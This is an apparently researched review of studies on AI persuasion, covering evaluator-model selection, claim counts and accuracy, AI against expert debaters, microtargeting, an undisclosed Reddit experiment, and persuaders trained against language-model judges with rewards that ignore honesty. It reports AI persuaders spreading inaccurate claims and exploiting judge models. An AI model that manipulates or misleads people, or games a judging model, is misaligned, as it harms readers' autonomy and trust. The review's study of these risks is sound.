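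Imitating successful conversations probably failed because a conversation's success is a poor measure of how persuasive each reply in it was. Some people were about to change their minds anyway, and successful conversations contain weak replies as well as strong ones. The evaluator model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could compare the two.

With commercial models, whose developers had already trained them extensively, the evaluator model helped much less:

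| Persuading models | Replies per turn | Gain from the evaluator model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small and large (Study 2) | 12 | +2.32 pp |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (Study 2) | 12 | −0.08 pp (p = 0.86) |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (Study 3) | 20 | +0.80 pp (p < 0.001) |
| Commercial models, both studies | 12 or 20 | +0.63 pp (p = 0.003) |

A true gain of 0.6 pp would fit both of the seemingly contradictory results for commercial models, because the p-value in Study 2 implies a standard error of about 0.5 pp. The commercial models achieved 9.8 pp without help, and the evaluator model brought the Llama models to about the same level (7.3 + 2.32 = 9.6 pp).

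### Why the gain was small for commercial models

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write more consistent replies, which leaves the evaluator model less to choose between. The best-of-k formula makes this easy to check roughly. Dividing the observed gains by m_k, which depends only on the number of candidates, leaves ρ · τ, the evaluator's accuracy times the spread in how persuasive the candidates really are:

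- Llama models: 2.32 / 1.63 = 1.42 pp
- commercial models in Study 3: 0.80 / 1.87 = 0.43 pp

So ρ · τ was about 70% lower for the commercial models. Either their replies varied less, or the evaluator model judged them less accurately. The first explanation is more likely because the evaluator model had learned from conversations with GPT-4o, so it should have been at least as good at judging GPT-4o's replies as Llama's. But the evaluator may also have worked mainly by rejecting bad replies. A small model sometimes loses track of the conversation or repeats itself, and an evaluator can learn to reject such replies without knowing anything subtle about readers.

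The formula was made for one message, but these conversations had about seven turns. If the gains from each turn add up, the Llama figure comes to about 0.2 pp per turn. They may not, since a good third reply may matter less after a good second one. The published main results give the gains the models achieved but not the gains the evaluator model predicted, so they don't show the transfer gap.

Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. In every conversation, the persuading model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. The evaluator model could choose only among replies written under that strategy, so it couldn't replace a weak story with a strong statistic. Choosing across strategies would probably have raised the gain. But a persuader could get some of that increase just by prompting the model to use a strategy that the researchers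 found works better on average.

### More claims, more persuasion

The best strategy, giving the reader a lot of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy was 1.37 pp better than that basic instruction. Psychologists have recommended moral reframing, which ties a position to the reader's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the reader's views, but both did worse than the basic instruction.

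The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations. Its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that led to more claims also persuaded more (correlation 0.77, with a very wide uncertainty interval of 0.09 to 0.99), and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. In the companion study of voters summarised in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, models also persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

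The number of claims explains much less of the evaluator model's gain. Choosing among replies led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. For commercial models in Study 3, 0.32 extra claims would account for 0.10 pp of the 0.80 pp gain. The calculation is crude because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to single replies. Still, most of the evaluator's gain seems to have come from something other than more claims, such as clearer writing, better timing or a weakness in how people judge. Across all the conditions in the trials, the researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among commercial models.

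Developers' own training can affect persuasiveness more than any of this. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, though the two are probably the same size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.59 points. If OpenAI's use of approval data caused the difference between the two versions, that would be evidence that ordinary ratings teach models to persuade. But OpenAI's training methods are not public, and many other things could have changed between the versions.

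### What a file on the reader added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They put the person's initial rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. They trained models on conversations that came with this information and with details such as age, gender, party and political knowledge. They also gave the same information to the evaluator model, both in training and when using it to choose replies.

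The effect was 8.5 pp without personalisation, and personalisation added 0.43 pp on average (uncertainty interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method in any trial added more than 1 pp. Using the earlier sample-size formula and the same assumptions about readers' ratings, a trial would need about 12,200 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.43 pp reliably.

The third method comes closest to testing whether an evaluator model can exploit an individual, because it used the reader's stated reasons for their view, which should reveal more than age or party. The researchers take the small gains from personalisation as evidence that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways, since personalisation can only help if different messages work on different people.

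That conclusion needs some care, because the model without a file still learned about its reader from everything the person wrote during the conversation. It could also respond to objections as they came up. The trials therefore measured what a file adds to a conversation. A file might help more when the persuader sends a single message and never hears back. The files also held fairly ordinary details, such as age and politics, and a record of what had changed the person's mind in the past might predict better.

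### The loss of accuracy

The researchers had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose:

- With the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies.
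- The March 2025 version made 12.53 pp fewer accurate claims than the August 2024 version.
- Choosing replies with the evaluator model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.22 pp.
- Imitation of successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 pp but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated the persuasive effect of combining the best model, strategy and training. It was 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with this combination averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, so a reader saw about seven inaccurate claims. An average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, so a reader saw about one.

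This doesn't show that the false claims caused the persuasion. In one arm of Study 2, the researchers explicitly told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. It persuaded slightly less than the same model with the ordinary fact-heavy strategy, though the difference could be chance (−0.73 pp, p = 0.16). Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests that the false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

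The fabrication arm is a weak test, however. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about a quarter of one claim in a conversation with ten claims. The trial could not have detected the effect of such a small change, even if invented facts were twice as persuasive as true ones. A proper test would need a model that lies often when asked to.

The trials also didn't measure false acceptance, because the 707 opinions were political positions with no established answer. The results show how much a persuader can change someone's opinion on a contested question, and that readers come to believe some false claims in the process.

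### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championship level, and professional canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 conversations. They could prepare in advance and earn large bonuses. The people being persuaded didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

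The AI systems were current commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They had the fact-heavy strategy that worked best in 2025, but no evaluator model. Across the first two studies, they moved people by 13.9 pp compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. They beat the elite debaters by 4.6 pp in the pooled analysis, and by 6.0 pp when the comparison used only the AI conversations from the same study. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 pp, and the AI systems beat them by 5.9 pp. AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups of readers. The true effects of human persuaders of the same kind had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp, so even an unusually good debater would rarely match the AI systems.

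The debaters then got a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. This was their first feedback on how persuasive they had been. Coached debaters didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led them by 4.1 percentage points. In this report's terms, coaching gave them a record of their queries and the answers, which helped little. But there were only 43 debaters, and they may have needed far more than a few sessions to learn from the results.

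### Holding AI to human length and speed

The most informative arm limited the AI. Unrestricted, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers delayed the AI's replies and told it to write about 51 words, but models followed the length instruction loosely. So they reset the target each day:

next target = (E − p · M) / (1 − p)

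The AI's next target length is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If 40% of the conversations had been collected and the AI had averaged 60 words when the goal was 51, the next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. By the end, the AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

The restricted AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. If the number of claims explained the whole difference, and its effect grew with the logarithm of the number, each doubling of claims would add about 2.6 pp. A persuader already making 37 claims would need 74 to gain another 2.6 pp, and would soon reach the limit of what people are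 willing to read.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89). Once the researchers accounted for it, they detected no difference between humans and AI. Readers also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation. This suggests the information mattered more than the warmth.

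There were only thirteen groups, and the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. Restricting the AI also shortened its messages and slowed it down. Some of the lost effect could have come from giving readers more time to think of counterarguments than they had when 294 words arrived within a second. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

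### False claims, real money and lasting effects

Readers could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with readers' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with a sense of having learned something, and about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than the total number (R² = 0.75).

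This is the closest either set of trials comes to measuring false acceptance. A reader who accepts a string of false statistics, learns something from them and shifts their opinion has been misled, even if the opinion itself is neither true nor false. But readers did not have to check anything, and nobody paid them for spotting errors. People with money at stake, or with time to look things up, would probably accept fewer false claims.

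To test whether the effect extends to behaviour, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus after a conversation and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. A pound just received for a survey is easier to give away than a monthly payment, so the size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary fundraising.

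The effects on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked the earlier participants again, and 2,782 re-rated their views, most about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is not distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was still 1.5 pp. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. So a persuader who wants lasting change would need to repeat the conversation or hold it shortly before a decision, such as a vote or a purchase.

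### What the trials imply about access

The AI persuaders that beat the debaters didn't need a model of any individual reader. Their main advantage from earlier testing was an instruction to use facts and evidence, which researchers had found most persuasive when they compared eight strategies on tens of thousands of people. That testing gave the researchers query access to an audience, and the AI then used the winning strategy on different people. The 2026 study didn't compare strategies again, so it doesn't show that this one was still the best for newer models.

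Messages with more claims persuade more, and the reason matters for the question of access. Hackenburg and colleagues list possible reasons that their data can't tell apart. Each claim might add a little persuasion. Readers might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a crude cue of the kind that training on approval seems to teach. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader.

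If that last reason is right, a persuader can make up for not knowing the reader by sending more arguments. Suppose 40 arguments exist for a position and each reader is open to exactly one of them, which the persuader can't identify. Twelve arguments would reach 30% of readers, and 37 would reach 93%. A persuader who knew the reader would need only one. Knowing the reader would therefore help a lot if the persuader could send only a short message, but very little if they could send all 40 arguments. This would explain why personalisation brings only small gains for a model that already argues at length. The gains would also be small if readers hardly differ, and these trials can't separate the two explanations, though a test with short messages could.

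These trials put little optimization pressure on the evaluator model because they chose among only 12 or 20 replies. By the best-of-k formula, choosing among 1,000 replies would double the Llama models' gain to about 4.6 pp, but only if the evaluator stayed as accurate on the replies that such a search would find. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether a persuader who searched hard would find weaknesses that ordinary conversation never reveals.

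Researchers have begun to build persuaders that search harder. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a small language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both the beliefs it produces during a conversation and the outcome. Its evaluation compares the trained model with other language models on 120 prepared scenarios. This is a useful test of the training method, but a persuader can do well by exploiting the system that plays the other side, and only a trial with people would show how well its performance carries over.

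Evaluator models are also improving. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) models how a person's beliefs change from turn to turn, and compares simulated conversations with a human sample of 84. The human persuaders earned a dollar for every 20 points they moved their partner. With 84 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift has a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as the gain from the evaluator model in the 2025 trials. A sample that size can rule out a badly wrong model, but it can't confirm that a model is accurate enough to guide a search for persuasive messages.

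A lack of data may hold back a persuader who wants to train heavily on belief change. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest, partly because transcripts that record how much each reader's beliefs changed could help others train persuasion models. The 2025 logs are also private. Anyone who wants an evaluator model of this quality has to pay for the conversations or run a service that already has them with people.

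## Whether the same argument works on different people

A persuader who can't pay for tens of thousands of recorded conversations may still be able to test ten messages on a few thousand people and send the most persuasive one to everyone else. This works only if the message that moved the test readers most also moves other people most. With classifiers, how well an attack on one works on another depends on the angle between their gradients. With people, it depends on the interaction between message and reader, meaning how much the relative persuasiveness of the messages varies from one reader to another.

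### The parts of a message's effect

Let E(x, h) be the belief change that message x causes in person h. Any set of such effects splits into four parts:

E(x, h) = μ + A(x) + B(h) + C(x, h)

Here μ is the average effect of all the messages on all the people. A(x), the message average, is how much better than μ message x does across everyone. B(h), the person average, is how much further than μ the messages move person h on average. C(x, h), the interaction, is whatever remains of x's effect on h.

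Only the interaction can make the best message differ from person to person. A persuader can use A(x) to choose one message to send to everybody, and B(h) to decide which people are worth contacting. B(h) doesn't affect which message is best, because it adds the same amount to every message.

Suppose a campaign for a new bus line has three messages and tests them on equal numbers of younger and older residents. These are the invented effects on support, in percentage points:

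| Message | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on journey times | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A passenger's story | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| An expert's endorsement | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The overall average effect μ is 4 pp. The story's average effect is also 4 pp, and older residents move 1 pp less than average, so without an interaction the story would move them by 3 pp. It moves them by 5 pp, so the interaction is +2 pp.

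If the campaign sends everyone the statistics, it gains 5 pp. If it sends older residents the story instead, it gains 6 pp on average. Personalisation therefore adds 1 pp, and in general it can never add more than

average over people of [highest A(x) + C(x, h)] − highest A(x)

If every interaction in the table were half as large, the gain from personalisation would fall from 1 pp to 0.25 pp. If they were a third as large or smaller, the gain would be zero, because no other message would beat the statistics in either group. So the same message can be best for both groups even if they respond differently to messages.

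In this example, every message moves both groups in the same direction, but younger residents move by 5 percentage points on average and older ones by 3. The most effective message also differs between the groups. A campaign that tested only on younger residents would send older ones the statistics, which move them by 3 points, instead of the story, which would move them by 5. Evidence that people move in the same direction, or even by similar amounts, therefore does not show that the same message is best for all of them.

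Interactions also require large samples to measure. Under the earlier assumptions, a persuader needs about 1,570 readers per message to detect that one message beats another by 2 points. To detect that this lead differs by 2 points between two equally large groups, the persuader needs four times as many, or about 6,300 per message.

### Opposed groups move the same way

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a draft of a book published in 2023, makes the best-known case that an argument that persuades one group tends to persuade others. Coppock, a political scientist, argues against a strong version of motivated reasoning, the theory that people twist new information to fit what they want to believe. That version predicts backlash, in which evidence against a view makes its holders more convinced of it. Backlash would be an extreme difference in how groups respond, because a message that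 persuaded one group would push another in the opposite direction.

In a famous 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper reported something like backlash. Coppock argues that such findings rest on weak research designs and that stronger designs reverse the conclusions. Drawing on 23 survey experiments, he argues that opposed groups respond to the same information "in the same direction and by about the same amount". Arguments for immigration, for example, slightly raise support among both its supporters and its opponents. The two groups still disagree because they started far apart.

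*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is an online discussion of the book among five political scientists. Coppock watched but didn't take part. The critics largely accepted that backlash is rare, and their objections were mostly about how far the finding extends.

John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if a message moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans. He acknowledged Coppock's answer in the book, that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal in a survey. Suppose 50% of one group and 90% of another support a policy, and an argument multiplies the odds of support by 1.5 in both. Support rises to 60% in the first group but only to 93% in the second, which had little room to rise. This ceiling shrinks the effect of every message in the second group but doesn't change the messages' ranking, so it matters less than it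 seems to a persuader choosing between them.

The critics also questioned Coppock's decision not to count group cues as persuasive information. Group cues are signals about where a person's own side stands, such as a party leader's endorsement. Sides and Eunji Kim argued that most political messages contain them, and Sides shared polling in which the gap between the parties had widened on many issues. Coppock's book attributes gaps between groups mainly to group cues and to people seeing different information, while his claim is about how people respond to the same information. Andrew Little, another critic, also saw no major contradiction between the polling and the book.

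Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether cues from party leaders make people less receptive to arguments. They paired 48 messages on 24 issues with contradicting cues from Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The cue from a reader's own leader changed opinions, often by more than the message did, but it didn't make the message less persuasive. This supports Coppock's claim about arguments. It also suggests that a persuader willing to use or invent cues can often change opinions more than an argument would, knowing only which party the reader supports.

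### Forty-nine advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured how much the effects of real political messages vary. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed advertisements from that year's presidential campaign to representative samples of Americans, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 participants.

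On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found little sign that the effect depended on the advertisement's tone or sponsor, the viewer's party, or whether the viewer lived in a closely contested state. They concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting.

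The effects were small but may have varied. The researchers estimated that the true effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments, which is larger than the average effect. An advertisement one standard deviation above average would be about 2.4 times as effective as the average one. By the best-of-k formula, a persuader who could perfectly identify the best of 49 advertisements would gain about 0.21 points, four times the average. The 0.07 estimate is uncertain, since tests for real variation between experiments fell just short of significance (p = 0.09 for ratings and 0.07 for votes).

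In his doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), Hewitt also concluded from large online experiments that campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that some are many times more effective than others. He found that none of the theories he tested reliably distinguished strong messages from weak ones, so campaigns have to run experiments to find out. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) document in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* that many campaigns now do.

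The evidence on whether a message's effect depends on its audience is mixed. When Coppock and colleagues split viewers by party and by type of state, the estimated standard deviation of the effects on ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.15, and a test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were equal (p = 0.0002). The groups differed little in their average response, so most of the extra variation probably came from interactions, meaning that particular advertisements worked better on some groups than on others. If the variances simply add, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, nearly twice that of the message averages. For example, advertisements favouring Democrats moved Democratic viewers by 0.106 points, while those favouring Republicans moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republican viewers showed no such difference. Splitting viewers in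 the same way showed no extra variation in the effects on voting intentions.

That difference among Democrats doesn't show that people need different arguments for the same conclusion, because the two kinds of advertisement supported opposite sides. The individual experiments were also so small that a ranking of advertisements within one party would be mostly noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one scale point, comparing 250 viewers with 250 controls gives a standard error of about 0.09 points. That is larger than the 0.07 spread between experiments, and splitting both groups into three parties raises it above 0.15.

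### Choosing a message for each group

To test whether the ranking of messages differs between groups, researchers can send each group the message that, according to earlier data, works best for it, and compare this with sending everyone the best single message. Sending different messages can do better only if the best message varies between groups. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) uses "targeting" to mean choosing who receives an existing message and "tailoring" to mean writing a message to suit its reader. Microtargeting is targeting based on data about individuals.

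Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News (2023) describes the method in *Study*. More than 23,000 people first saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements for it. The policies were a universal basic income and an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. They then showed more than 5,000 other people either the advertisement the model chose for them, the best single advertisement or a random one.

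Targeting on one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement moved people by 2 percentage points, targeted ones would move them by up to 3.4. So the most persuasive message can differ between groups by enough to matter. But the advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

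Targeting on up to four attributes worked no better than targeting on one. This could mean that people within a party mostly share a best message, or that there were too few data to detect a benefit from using more attributes. Suppose a campaign tests ten advertisements on 10,000 people, 1,000 per advertisement. If it splits the viewers by one attribute with two values, it has 500 people for each combination of group and advertisement. With four such attributes, there are 16 groups and about 60 people per combination. At a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each average rises from 0.9 to about 2.5 points, which is as large as many persuasive effects. A good model can reduce this problem by combining information from similar groups, but can't eliminate it.

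Jacobs-Harukawa ran a smaller test six days before the 2020 US presidential election. He showed 1,416 people randomly chosen advertisements from a set of five attacking Biden, each aimed at a different audience, on subjects such as gun rights and military veterans. A model trained on the responses then used nine personal characteristics to select the advertisement it predicted would be most damaging for each of 845 other people. Targeting had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Among people who supported neither party and hadn't yet voted, it increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with random advertisements.

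He then split the gain into "better advertisements" (A here), which comes from showing the strongest ones more often, and "better allocations" (C here), which comes from matching advertisements to people. He attributes 98% of the gain in the unaligned group to matching. But this group had only 586 people, and the two significant results were among nine that he tested for people who hadn't voted. He also didn't randomise who went into which group, but put the first arrivals in the random group and the later ones in the targeted group. And he chose advertisements for different audiences, so none was likely to be best for everybody, which made a large interaction more likely.

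Targeting may also work outside politics. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* examines messages that encourage people to buy efficient light bulbs. It estimates that targeting on twenty characteristics would reduce the average energy intensity of people's choices to 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best single message. With ten characteristics, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87. These differences are small, but the study associates an improvement of 0.01 with a fall of more than 0.5% in energy use. More data about people improved targeting here, a benefit Tappin and colleagues did not find, but these figures are estimates from a fitted model.

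### Writing a message for each reader

A persuader can also give a language model a description of the reader and ask for a tailored message, instead of choosing from tested messages. The message then depends on the model's guess about what such a person finds convincing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this approach with 200-word messages that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote on four political issues. Some readers received a message tailored to their real attributes, some a message tailored to false ones, and some the best message GPT-4 could write without information about them.

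| Message | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Best untailored message | 6.20 pp |
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.83 pp |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 pp |

The difference between the top two rows could be chance (p = 0.226). On two of the four issues, though, tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than untailored ones. On sanctions against China, tailored messages moved readers by 7.29 percentage points, compared with 11.94 for untailored ones.

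The false attributes allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. If wrong details hurt a message as much as right ones help it, an average tailored message has an effect of about 4.0 pp, halfway between the two tailored rows. Writing for a particular type of person then reduced the effect by 2.2 pp, and writing for the right type recovered only 0.9 pp. GPT-4 seems to have lost more in the message average than it gained from the interaction.

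Tailoring messages to nine of a reader's attributes instead of one made no significant difference to how persuasive they were, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or that training on human feedback may have taught it to reduce each group to its most common opinion. Either would make tailored messages sound stereotyped. Consistent with this, readers were 3 percentage points more likely to guess that a message came from an AI system when it was tailored.

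*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) compared four approaches in two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on the role of teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the person, argued with them for six turns, or interviewed them for six turns to draw out their own reasons for changing their mind. The approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 percentage points, but could easily have missed a smaller gain from tailoring or conversation.

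The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries overlapped strongly across the four approaches, so tailoring had changed the presentation of the arguments much more than their content. This allowed a clean comparison of styles, but it leaves open whether readers would respond more to a different argument. In the bus example, this is like rewriting the statistics for older residents who would have preferred the story.

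Other experiments have found that tailoring helps. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better when it had personal data about its opponent. A debate gives the model more chances to use this data than a single message does, but the much larger trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used conversations, and personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points. Most likely, tailoring usually brings a small gain that varies by issue and method, so small experiments sometimes fail to detect it and sometimes overestimate it.

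The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political advertisements to readers' personalities and found small but consistent gains in how persuasive readers rated them across four studies. They estimated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, counting a person as persuaded if the rating passed the middle of a five-point scale. O'Keefe's review showed that such ratings are a poor guide to which of two messages changes more minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three later studies in which matched advertisements kept their advantage despite pop-up warnings about targeting.

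The targeting experiments that found clear gains used a model fitted to how people had responded to particular messages, while the tailoring experiments relied mostly on a language model's generalizations about a group. The games of Dezfouli and colleagues showed the same pattern. To exploit differences in how people respond to a message, a persuader seems to need records of how different people responded to the same messages.

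### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

All these experiments used volunteers who knew they were in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract from the University of Zurich, reports a test on people who didn't know they were being studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

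The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of comment:

- A generic comment, for which the language models received only the post.
- A personalised comment, for which they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- A comment by a model that the researchers had further trained on past comments that earned a delta.

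The models wrote 16 candidates for each post, and a language-model judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament. The account posted the winner after a delay of around 15 minutes.

Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. Comments from the further-trained model earned one 9% of the time, which fits the 2025 conversation trials, where imitation also failed. The rate for human comments was about 3%, but the researchers took this figure from the forum's ordinary traffic, not from a randomised group. They also left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478.

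With about 160 posts in each condition, the 1-percentage-point difference between personalised and generic comments has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out either that the personal profile had no effect or that it raised the success rate by half. A delta also shows only that the post's author publicly said their view had changed, on a forum where people go to have their views challenged.

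The users had not agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with machines. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but the researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. This was a serious ethical failure, because people who write about their personal beliefs should be able to refuse to be experimented on. The researchers didn't publish a full paper after users objected, so the results have not had the review a journal article would receive.

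### Weak points that group averages hide

Researchers have mostly tested transfer with short political messages. Apart from the Reddit comments, participants usually read or watched these messages as part of a survey. Sides and Little both stressed this problem in their discussion of Coppock's book, and Sides cited research suggesting that effects are smaller outside surveys. Small effects also make rankings hard to measure.

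Most of the messages were also honest, or at least no more misleading than ordinary campaigning. False arguments might transfer differently, because their success depends on whether the reader notices the flaw. A false claim about a drug might fool Democrats and Republicans equally but fail with nurses. Its effect would then vary with the reader's knowledge, which few of these studies examined. The closest evidence is an experiment by Wen and colleagues. The evaluators were all short of time, and most made more errors after the model was trained. If this is typical, a majority vote among evaluators would offer little protection.

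The studies also compare groups, and groups can have the same average response even when the people within them respond differently. Suppose two messages argue for the same policy. The first moves only half the people in each party, by 6 points, and the second moves only the other half, also by 6 points. Each message then moves both parties by an average of 3 points. A trial would find parallel persuasion and no difference between the messages, but a persuader who could tell the two halves apart could send each the message that works on it and move everyone by 6 points.

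Average results can also hide effects on behaviour. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on mobilising voters but did affect particular subgroups.

Hidden differences between individuals are very hard to find in an ordinary trial because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. Uneven effects do make the answers of people who saw the message slightly more spread out. In the example, the standard deviation would rise from 20 points to about 20.2 if a person's response were unrelated to their starting opinion. Detecting that increase reliably would take more than 60,000 readers in each group, and it still wouldn't show who belonged to which half. To learn that, a persuader would have to watch how the same people respond to many messages over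 time.

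## Arguments optimised against language-model judges and simulated people

A persuader with no access to an audience can practise on language models instead. This avoids the main difficulties of querying people, because a model can read any number of versions of an argument and retains no memory of earlier ones. But the practice helps only if models respond to arguments in roughly the way people do, and if an argument that works on one model also works on others. An argument that works on only one model may just exploit a flaw in that model.

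### Practising on a language-model judge

Language models often give up correct answers even when nobody has trained the persuader. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on difficult multiple-choice questions, then sent them three rounds of misleading arguments. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which held up best, fell from 55.85% to 27.32%, a loss of about half of its correct answers. Arguments for the correct answer worked better, leading it to give up 85% of its wrong ones. Models also differ a lot in how well they resist, and *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o resisted misinformation much better than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

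Persuaders improve with practice. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) reports that training raised a persuader's success rate against the target it practised on from about 24% to over 93%. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng, 2025) found that reinforcement learning makes even small models significantly more persuasive.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked at what such a persuader learns. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, received a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to convince a larger model playing a juror. The juror model gave a probability of conviction after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward was

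reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · (format score)

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the probabilities at the start and after the third turn, and the format score only checks that the answer has the right layout. Nothing in the reward depends on honesty.

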